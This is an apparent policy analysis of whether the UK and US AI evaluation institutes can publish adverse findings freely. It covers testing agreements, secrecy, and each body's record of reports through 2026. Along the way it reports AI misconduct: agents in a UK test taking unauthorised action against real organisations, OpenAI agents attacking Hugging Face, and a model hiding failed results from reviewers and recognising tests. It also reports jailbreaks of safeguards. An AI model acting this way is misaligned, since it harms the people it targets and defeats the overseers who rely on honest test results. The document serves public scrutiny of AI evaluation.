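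The institute belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body, which puts a layer of management between the testers and the ministry. The ministry still has a visible role, and announced the appointment of the first director, Kim Myung-joo, for a term that runs until 11 November 2027 (Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*). A fixed term gives a director some security if nobody can end it early. At the opening, Kim called the institute a collaborative body and "not a regulatory agency", and promised that Korean AI companies would face no obstacles when they expanded abroad (Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Institute Director*). He could keep that promise by helping companies meet foreign safety standards, but it would be harder to keep if the institute published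 evidence that one of their models was unsafe.

South Korea's science ministry published unflattering scores under pressure in August 2026. It runs a contest to develop national AI models, and it unexpectedly released detailed results after a losing company, Motif, raised concerns. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) reported 70.6 points for the winner, SKT, and 65.8 for Motif, which had come top on one benchmark but done worse with experts and users. The contest measured model quality, not safety. The pressure came from a company that wanted more disclosure, whereas a company with an adverse safety finding would usually want less.

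Australia's institute was still being set up in May 2026, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia and Britain agreed to share expertise on AI risks and good testing practice. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reported that the new institute will monitor and test AI and share information about it. The public may never see the information that the two governments share with each other.

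### What companies and governments have agreed

British and American evaluators need agreements with developers to test unreleased models. Very little is public about any of the three terms that matter most for publication: what the evaluator must keep confidential, whether the developer can review a report before it is published, and what happens if the developer withdraws access.

The fullest public text is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which is voluntary, not legally binding, and runs for 36 months. Google DeepMind agreed to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models and to exchange information on their capabilities and risks.

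Most of the memorandum covers other subjects. Google DeepMind and DSIT would explore a version of Google's Gemini model for government departments. The company would also try to develop a version based on England's national curriculum, and give British scientists priority access to its research tools. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, signed for the government.

This arrangement gives DSIT several reasons to stay on good terms with a company whose models its evaluator tests. If UK AISI found that Gemini's safeguards were easy to defeat, the report might appear while officials were discussing the use of Gemini in schools. The finding would be highly relevant to their decision, a strong argument for publishing it, but it would also be awkward for everyone who had announced the partnership.

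The memorandum addresses one conflict of interest by stating that taking part will neither help nor harm Google DeepMind when it competes for government contracts. It has no similar clause to protect test results, and it doesn't mention publishing findings, reviewing drafts or withdrawing access. Its only terms on handling data concern privacy.

Other documents may contain answers. The memorandum allows for "existing or future binding agreements", and the company was already supplying models for testing. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* also announced a separate research agreement that provides for shared data and joint publications. The company's account, Isaac and Larter's (2025) *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, described that agreement as focused on foundational safety and security research. A company that co-writes a paper has a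 say in its wording, though the paper can still be good science. Readers therefore need to know whether a result came from joint research or from an evaluation of the company.

The American agreements are harder to examine. NIST announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). They gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

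It is unclear whether the renegotiation changed the publication terms. NIST didn't publish the old and new texts side by side, and its announcement gave no details about confidentiality, the developer's right to review a draft, or how an agreement ends. NIST described the purposes of the agreements as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements, and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition, all of which an evaluator could do without publishing results.

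Companies have some good reasons to keep contracts private. A contract might reveal launch plans, or describe how testers connect to an unreleased model, which would help a thief. But a clause that gives the developer, say, ten days to correct factual errors reveals neither, and the same is true of a clause that lets the developer veto a report. Governments could publish those terms and keep the technical annexes secret.

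Without the evaluator's founding documents, testing agreements and secrecy rules, a reader can't interpret a gap in a report. A missing paragraph may have contained a real trade secret that the evaluator agreed to remove. The company may have insisted on cutting it, or the testers may never have written it because they expected an argument or feared losing access to the next model.

### Good reasons to withhold details

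Some secrecy protects the public, and some of it should be permanent. If a model produces weapon-making instructions during a test, the evaluator should never publish them or the prompts that reliably produce them.

Unpatched flaws usually need to be kept secret only temporarily. A tester who finds a way past a model's safeguards should tell the developer first and publish once the developer has had time to fix the flaw. Computer security researchers have long worked this way, often with a deadline of about 90 days so that a company can't delay forever. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* includes a September 2025 post, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on how far such practices can be adapted to AI safeguards.

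The approach works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer can release a safer version, but can't recall the copies that people already have. An evaluator might have to choose between warning the public about a fault that will remain in those copies and keeping quiet indefinitely. The choice should depend on whether attackers are likely to find the fault without help and whether defenders can act on the warning.

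Trade secrets can include a model's design, its training methods and unreleased features. Companies wouldn't hand over such information if evaluators published it freely. Disclosing that a product failed a safety test may reduce the company's sales, but commercial harm alone doesn't make a fact a trade secret, and customers can often discover such failures by using the product.

Classified methods are the hardest for outsiders to judge. The AI Security Institute says that detailed work on how an AI system could cause harm often requires highly sensitive information about particular threats and the people behind them. Even a score can sometimes reveal what the government knows. If officials announced that a model had solved 9 out of 10 steps in a secret weapons test, a hostile government might infer that the model's answers were worth studying. Officials could reasonably publish a broader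 statement instead, such as that the model gives substantial help with dangerous work and needs stronger safeguards.

The UK AI Safety Institute's early work on microbiology shows how an evaluator can release a finding without its dangerous detail. The institute put 101 microbiology questions to language models released between 2021 and 2023, and reported that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over the period. It published the subject, the number of questions and the change in scores, but not the questions or the answers.

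The summary showed policymakers that the models were improving quickly in a field relevant to biological weapons, without revealing how to grow or modify a microbe. But the secrecy kept outsiders from judging how hard the questions were or whether a 60% score was dangerous. The summary also left out the models' names, which is harder to defend on security grounds if the models were already on sale, since anyone could have tested them.

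### When "security" covers embarrassment

Critics of this kind of secrecy can point out that dangerous findings are often embarrassing too. Suppose a ministry buys a chatbot for its staff and the evaluator then discovers an easy way to make it reveal private documents. Publishing the details would help attackers, but it would also show that the ministry had bought an unsafe product. An official could cite security while withholding the report mainly to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders couldn't check without the withheld information.

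The usual reply is that a real security concern should apply to particular passages, and an official should be able to explain in general terms what harm publishing them would cause and when the danger will pass. In the chatbot example, the method of attack could stay secret until the supplier had fixed the fault. The ministry could still tell its staff immediately that the product was leaking documents, and publish the full report later. If officials wanted to suppress the whole report even after the repair, the security explanation would look much weaker.

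Courts already make similar judgements about trade secrets. Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) describes a 2024 competition case in which Germany's Federal Supreme Court required disclosure to be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate" and weighed the needs of the investigation against commercial confidentiality. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) also treats trade secrecy under the Act as conditional, with an authority, rather than the company, deciding how far it should limit transparency.

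The EU's 2026 evaluation rules set out a procedure for handling secrecy claims in cases that may lead to a fine. The Commission can require a company to mark each passage it considers secret, justify each claim, and supply a redacted copy with a short description of what it has removed. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosing a genuine secret. The company then has a week to object. If it does, the Commission can issue a decision that gives its reasons and sets a release date at least a week away.

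This procedure makes it hard for a company to withhold an entire document by making a vague claim. It helps much less when the government wants the secrecy, because the Commission rules on companies' claims but nobody rules on its own. A company must describe what it has removed, but the regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish a list of the evaluations it has kept secret or explain why.

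The reply to the critics is therefore convincing for trade secrets and for flaws that a developer can fix. It is weaker for classified material, because an official may be unable to describe the danger without revealing part of it. Someone with security clearance could check the claim, but that person would need to be independent of the department that publication might embarrass. The published British, American and European texts don't give anyone that job.

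## The British record: what the AI Security Institute has published since 2023

UK AISI's founding documents do not specify who approves its reports, so its publication record is better evidence of how freely it can publish. The institute has published bad news about AI in general, about several American models and once about its own testing, but reports that embarrassed the government of the day are much harder to find.

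### From the science department to the Cabinet Office

Rishi Sunak created the institute as prime minister in 2023, and his government placed it in DSIT. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he argued that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that democratic institutions should do the marking. His argument does not cover cases where the government has a stake in the result.

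On 14 February 2025 DSIT renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change included a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's science organisation. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute criticised this as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence, and warned that such systems have security weaknesses of their own. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and promised to keep both Houses of Parliament informed about the institute's work. The partnership probably affects publication more than the new name does, because officials are more likely to classify results from joint work with a defence laboratory.

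The institute moved to the Cabinet Office between mid-June and November 2026, most likely in the reorganisation that followed Andy Burnham's arrival as prime minister in July. DSIT still existed on 16 June, when a member of the House of Lords asked what evidence it needed before funding a British AI model, according to the official record of the debate (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A letter of 7 September from the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee listed the AI minister's departments as the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). By November, the institute's GOV.UK page listed it as part of the Cabinet Office.

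It is unclear why the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. The new department's name suggests that it took over DSIT's work on science, so the institute may have needed another department to host it, and the Cabinet Office already coordinates national security policy. Burnham may also have wanted easy access to the institute's advice. The institute's website still named DSIT on 30 November, probably because nobody had updated the footer.

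The move formally took the institute out of a ministry that courts investors, but the same AI minister serves in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, also announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by Burnham, to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". The institute's new host therefore also has a mandate to promote AI, and fewer people there stand between the institute's directors and the prime minister.

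### A sample of the published record

In its early reports, including its microbiology results, the institute didn't name the models it had tested. In May 2024 it reported on five models under colour names such as Red and Blue, and found all of them highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards).

By the end of 2024 the institute was naming some of the models it tested. It and its American counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 mostly gave aggregate results again. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its small cyber range. The Zero Energy report followed in December.

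The table sorts these publications, along with a report from August 2026 about an accident in the institute's own testing.

| Publication | Model named? | Developer's country | Is the result adverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early microbiology test | No | Not given | Yes, for the technology: scores rose from about 5% to 60% |
| Tests of five models, May 2024 | No | Not given | Yes: basic jailbreaks worked on all five |
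| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Yes | United States | Yes: testers routinely got past the safeguards |
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | Yes | United States | Mostly not: it performed much like comparable models |
| Frontier AI Trends Report, December 2025 | Mostly aggregated | Mostly not given | Yes, for the industry: safeguards had weaknesses |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | United States | Yes: first to complete the small cyber range |
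| Incident report, August 2026 | Not in the opening summary | Not given there | Yes, for the institute itself |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | Yes | United States | Yes: two models broke in on every completed run |

All the named models in the table are American. The institute has also assessed a Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with the American centre. No report in the sample names a model from a British developer. The closest to a British developer is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. DSIT has a partnership with Google DeepMind, so a report that Gemini's safeguards had failed would be especially awkward for ministers. The sample contains no such report, but it is small, so this may be chance.

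The British government signed partnership agreements with the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. UK AISI's reports on their models are therefore some evidence that it can publish unwelcome facts about companies the government wants to please.

It is less certain how unwelcome those facts were. A company may not mind a report that its model is extremely capable, since customers pay for capability. The institute wrote that the Zero Energy result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" cyber rating for both models. A report that testers defeated a product's safeguards is more clearly adverse, and the only such report in the table about a named model is the 2024 one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

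The AI Security Institute's least flattering publication is its *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026. The institute's testers had given AI agents a cyber security challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, and run it 122 times across several models. On 28 July the security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. In 10 of the runs, about 8%, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute published an account and a full technical report a week later.

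A week is fast for any public body, and the report was embarrassing for both the institute and its host department. But the people and organisations the agents had targeted might have discovered the activity and gone public themselves, which would have made staying silent riskier than publishing. So we can't tell from the report what the institute would do with an embarrassing result that only its own staff knew about.

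Much of the institute's output contains no verdict on a particular company's model. The AI Security Institute's list of posts from late May to the end of June 2026 includes an agreement with its Australian counterpart, a joint statement with Germany, a release of engineering tools and a new benchmark. The benchmark, RealityTest, checks in five languages whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked.

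### Findings that nobody outside can count

Seven of the eight publications in the table are adverse in some way. A department that suppressed most bad results would normally publish a much lower share, so this is some evidence against wholesale suppression of bad news about AI. The evidence is limited because the table lists prominent reports rather than a random sample. UK AISI's job is also to find dangers, and it gains attention and perhaps money by finding them. Unlike staff in a promotional department, its staff therefore have a reason to publish alarming results.

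The bigger difficulty is that the institute's total number of tests is not public. It may have completed many more than these, and the public record would look the same whether the unpublished results were all adverse or all reassuring.

None of the reports in the sample is about a chatbot that a ministry has bought, or about whether a government AI programme is safe. The institute may never have run such tests, which would fit its focus on the most advanced models, or it may have run them and told only the officials concerned. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and the two possibilities have very different implications for publication independence.

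Peter Wallich, formerly UK AISI's senior AI risk manager, told GovInsider in *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that red-teaming had revealed models bypassing safeguards "in ways institutions were not fully expecting". UK AISI has published similar conclusions, so his remark does not suggest that it was hiding worse ones, although a single interview is very weak evidence.

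### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's most prominent warning is a four-page letter to Burnham from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They wrote that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers want. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter at length and gives the evidence behind it.

Part of that evidence concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human involvement. OpenAI had valued its September use of research agents at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The directors warned that AI development could speed up and pass to AI systems just as humans were losing the ability to monitor them.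 They had to rely on the companies for both figures, so even this warning depended partly on what developers chose to disclose.

The letter also covered the institute's measurements of how long a cyber task AI can complete by itself. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, but that by February, with newer models, it was doubling in under five. Tasks become nearly three times as long in a year at the earlier rate, and more than five times as long if the length doubles every five months. The strongest models released since February were improving even faster.

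The most adverse result for a named company concerned OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Faisal's account of the institute's evaluation, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When reviewing transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In 85% of runs, the model suspected that it was being tested. This makes good test results less reassuring, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere.

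In their overall conclusion, the directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, potentially causing serious harm.

The letter is dated Sunday 29 November. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before, and on Monday he quoted the letter's conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office said he had asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon. The office posted its own announcement at 3.14 pm and the letter ten minutes later. That evening it added *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

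The directors' words were blunt, and there is no sign that ministers changed them. But publication independence also includes deciding whether and when to publish, and by the government's account the prime minister made the request. If he had kept the letter private, outsiders might never have known it existed. They also cannot know whether the directors had sent him earlier letters that he did not release.

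The message also supported the international agreement he wanted to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. This "Manchester Compact" would cover human control over AI, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks, and AI that serves the public.

The institute also had something to gain from the warning. Burnham offered its expertise to other countries and to AI companies, and the institute was due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. His office pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for several purposes, including tests of the most advanced models. A body that tests AI for danger doesn't risk its budget by telling ministers that the danger is growing, though this doesn't make the warning wrong.

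The letter did create a political problem for the government. In September more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Supporters of the ban can now quote the government's own scientists. Burnham shared the letter anyway, so avoiding awkward arguments cannot have been his only concern.

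Even so, none of the passages that journalists quoted criticises a British policy. It would be a much harder test of independence if the directors published a letter telling Burnham that voluntary testing had failed, or that a ministry should stop using a particular model, without waiting for him to ask.

### The technology chief's second job

Until the end of September 2026, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office said the adviser's work covered the public sector, national security and economic growth. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps companies build data centres. She was therefore helping to lead tests of AI models while working on a programme to attract AI investment.

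There is no evidence that Leung delayed or softened a finding, and she gave up the two full-time jobs for personal reasons. The arrangement had a clear advantage, since the prime minister's adviser understood the test results and could explain them without going through several layers of officials. But one of the usual safeguards, keeping a report from the prime minister's office until the day before publication, was almost impossible to apply when the adviser could already have learned the findings in her other job.

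Leung's new posts, as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, still overlap, though less than before. The government also said it would appoint a new AI adviser to the prime minister. If that person had no role at the institute, limits on pre-release access would at least be workable.

### Parliament waits for a meeting

Parliament can question an evaluator about unpublished work, but the Business and Trade Committee had trouble arranging a meeting with UK AISI. The committee asked in July 2026 to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. Nobody confirmed the request for almost two months. The institute then offered a date in the autumn conference recess, when the MPs would be away. Byrne told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" and asked for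 a reply by 15 September and a date when Parliament was sitting.

There are innocent explanations for the slow reply. The institute was dealing with a new prime minister, a change of department and the security incident in its own tests, all during the summer holidays. Replying slowly about a meeting is also very different from hiding a result. But the contrast with November is uncomfortable. The prime minister wanted a letter published then, and the institute published it the day after it was dated. A committee that could have asked about unpublished findings waited two months to be offered a date it could not use.

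Kyle's promise to keep both Houses informed doesn't solve this problem, because a minister can choose what goes into the updates. A committee can ask which tests the institute has finished, which reports are overdue and who asked for changes. Regular hearings with the directors would be more useful for this than a minister's summary, even if some of the answers had to be private.

### Access that companies can refuse

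In the June 2026 debate in the House of Lords, a peer said that UK AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their public launch. Some of these weaknesses could have let a user extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic went ahead with the release anyway, and asked whether the institute should have a legal power to delay or prevent such launches.

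According to Hansard, the minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models, and she didn't dispute the rest. She pointed to the government's advice to companies and regulators, and defended the policy of leaving AI risks to each sector's regulator. When another peer asked whether Anthropic was fixing a jailbreak, she said that the institute gives feedback to developers and publishes its findings so that others can act on them.

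The exchange shows that the finding had reached Parliament by 16 June, so nobody had managed to suppress it. It also shows how much importance ministers place on publication. It doesn't settle whether, before releasing the model, Anthropic had closed the particular gaps the testers found.

The minister also said that the institute gets early access because developers respect it. Good technical work can earn that respect, and a company has reasons to want skilled outsiders to find its faults before criminals do. But a company can also refuse access, as Anthropic did in September 2026. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about a Financial Times report that the company had withheld its latest model.

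Without that newspaper report, MPs might have had nothing to ask about. If the institute listed the models it had requested as well as those it had tested, a company that refused would suffer some damage to its reputation.

An MP had already raised similar doubts after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In a letter published by UK Parliament, the MP asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether it was considering legal requirements.

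## The American record: from public reports to the 2026 publication halt

The American centre has published less about American models than its British counterpart. Its last report on a particular American model came out in December 2024. Since the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June 2025, it has released six reports on particular models, all Chinese. Officials reportedly told the centre in June 2026 to stop publishing model assessments, but three of the six reports came out after that.

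### What was public by May 2026

The two 2024 reports, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, came from the joint tests with UK AISI, while Joe Biden was president. The Claude report described testers routinely getting past the safeguards, which is still the clearest adverse finding the centre has released about an American company.

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the centre's finding that three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, commented that "American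 AI dominates". The difference in compliance rates is hard to dismiss, but his comment shows how well the finding suited the government.

CAISI followed in December with a report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It found the model to be the most capable Chinese one at its release, though still behind the leading American models. CAISI also measured censorship, and found that the model agreed with about 26% of a list of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

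The next report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, appeared on 1 May 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On one set of hacking challenges, V4 Pro scored 32%, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing that treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*θ*−*δ*)), and CAISI chose the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. The estimates depend on which tasks are included, so an evaluator could make a model look better or worse by choosing tasks after seeing the results, but CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand.

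In the same report, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match on price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The centre had reported in September that DeepSeek was behind on cost. Its staff could therefore still publish a finding that favoured a Chinese competitor, at least in a report whose headline was the American lead.

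Four days later NIST announced that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. By then the centre had published five reports on particular models, covering seven in all. If each model counts as one evaluation, at most about 17% of the centre's evaluations had led to a public report. The share may be much smaller, because NIST gave the total while describing the centre's agreements with developers and may have counted only tests made under them. In that case only the two reports from 2024 would count, and the share would be at most about 5%.

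Some of the unpublished tests covered models that companies had not yet released, which is a good reason for temporary secrecy. But NIST's announcement did not list the models tested, so outsiders cannot tell which results stayed private after the models were released.

### April to July 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI policy news outlet Transformer, attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The dismissal is well established, but its motive remains uncertain. Neither Transformer nor the Associated Press connected the dismissal with a test result. By contrast, President Trump's dismissal of the head of labour statistics in 2025 followed weak jobs figures. Still, Burns's successors had reason to be careful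 about annoying the White House.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month. At about that time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeats this account from an unnamed senior Commerce official who spoke to the news site The Information. If the official is right, the White House was involved in running the centre before the publication halt.

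In May the Commerce Department removed from its website a section about the centre's new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation, according to Transformer. NIST's list of the centre's announcements is consistent with this. In early December it had no entry for the agreements, and nothing between the DeepSeek V4 Pro report of 1 May and an assessment published in July.

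On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on innovation and security in advanced AI. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) to Cairncross and Kratsios, Trump told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber-defence agency to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. They would also decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director would decide when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers.

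Budd's list of officials in charge does not include the Commerce secretary, so the order gave a large part of cyber testing to people outside the centre's own department. It also made those results secret by default.

The Wall Street Journal reported a week later, on 9 June, that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. The newspaper cited multiple people familiar with the matter, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Budd's letter relied on the Journal's report, not on a government document. The halt is therefore credible, but its terms are unknown. The instruction may have covered every model assessment, only those of American models, or only those that officials had not cleared.

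Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the model in question days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities. But Transformer found that the centre's work had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access.

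Almost any finding about the model's danger would have undermined one side of that dispute, either the officials who blocked the model or the people who wanted it back. Without a published evaluation, nobody outside government could judge whether either group had followed the evidence.

Fall left in July after three months. Johnson reported in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the Commerce Department confirmed Fall's departure but gave no further details. Unnamed sources told the news site Axios that he had resigned. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of the centre, which still had no permanent director in November.

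### The reports that still came out

The Associated Press overstated the halt when it reported on 8 November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). NIST's list includes three model assessments from after the reported halt, as well as advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. By early December the centre was also asking for comments on a draft guide to uplift studies, with a deadline of 22 February 2027.

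The first of the three assessments concerned GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The centre finished the assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, at about the level of an American model from the previous December. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building working attacks. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The centre reported a favourable result too, finding that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking attempts better than other open-weight models.

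Six days later the centre and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a week after the model's release and four days before its weights were due to be made public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main exercises. The first was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. In the second, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in software that runs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

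The centre's assessment of another Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, followed on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, cited it alongside the company's own tests. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and reported that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the contrast.

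These are the centre's reports on particular models since 2024:

| Published | Models | Developer's country | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | Testers routinely got past the safeguards |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | United States | Much like comparable models |
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | China | Behind American models, with weak security |
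| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Behind American models; heavily censored in Chinese |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | About eight months behind, but often cheaper |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | Probably the best open-weight model; mixed safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | Well behind in cyber-attacks; safeguards did not stop them |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

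If half of the centre's tests since June 2025 were of American models, and nationality played no part in deciding what to publish, the chance of six reports in a row on Chinese models would be less than 2%. Nationality, or something closely linked to it, must have influenced those decisions.

Confidentiality could explain much of the pattern. The centre needs a company's consent to test an unreleased American model, and the company may insist on secrecy. The centre needed no agreement with Z.ai to test GLM-5.2, because it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. In its AI Action Plan, the administration also told the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate". Public warnings about a downloadable model also give attackers little help, since they can study the model themselves.

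Confidentiality is a weaker explanation for models already on sale. The centre has tested many of those, because it needs American scores to compare with the Chinese ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) published the American scores in July, after the reported halt. On the browser-exploit benchmark, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. CAISI had turned off some of the American models' safeguards for the test. Because the report is about GLM-5.2, the 57% score serves as evidence that America is ahead, although it would be a warning about a powerful tool for attackers in a report about Mythos Preview.

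The published comparisons also contain little unfavourable evidence about American safeguards. In the GLM-5.2 tests, the American models kept their public safeguards on for the biology questions and did better. For Kimi K3, the centre did not report how easily an attacker could defeat the safeguards on the stronger American models. UK AISI's work suggests that American safeguards did have weaknesses. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. The centre may have missed them, or it may have reported its own discoveries privately without public credit.

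The three later reports all assessed Chinese models whose weights were public or soon would be, and all reached conclusions that suited American companies. A joint report with a foreign partner, like the one on Kimi K3, may also be harder to block, but the GLM-5.2 assessment was published six days earlier without a British co-author. An assessment of an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, would help to show which of these factors affect publication, especially if the results were poor.

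The censorship scores that appeared in the Kimi K2 Thinking report are missing from the reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The DeepSeek report came out five weeks before the reported halt, so the June instruction cannot be the original cause. A small staff may have decided that cyber-attacks mattered more, or officials may have left the scores out for diplomatic reasons. The omissions fit poorly with the theory that the centre publishes whatever makes China look bad.

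### Security and the case for publishing

The government has a reasonable security argument for some secrecy. Besides the usual reasons for withholding attack methods, a foreign intelligence service might use a detailed account of what an unreleased model can do to decide which model to steal. The NSA could also improve the tests with what it knows about real attacks, and it will share that information more readily if the results stay classified.

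This argument does not justify withholding every report on a leading model. In the GLM-5.2 report, officials published scores for how well American models build cyber-attacks, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a limited group. A bare score that is safe to print in an assessment of a Chinese model should usually be safe to print in an assessment of the American model itself. The case for secrecy is stronger for unreleased models and for the methods behind a score.

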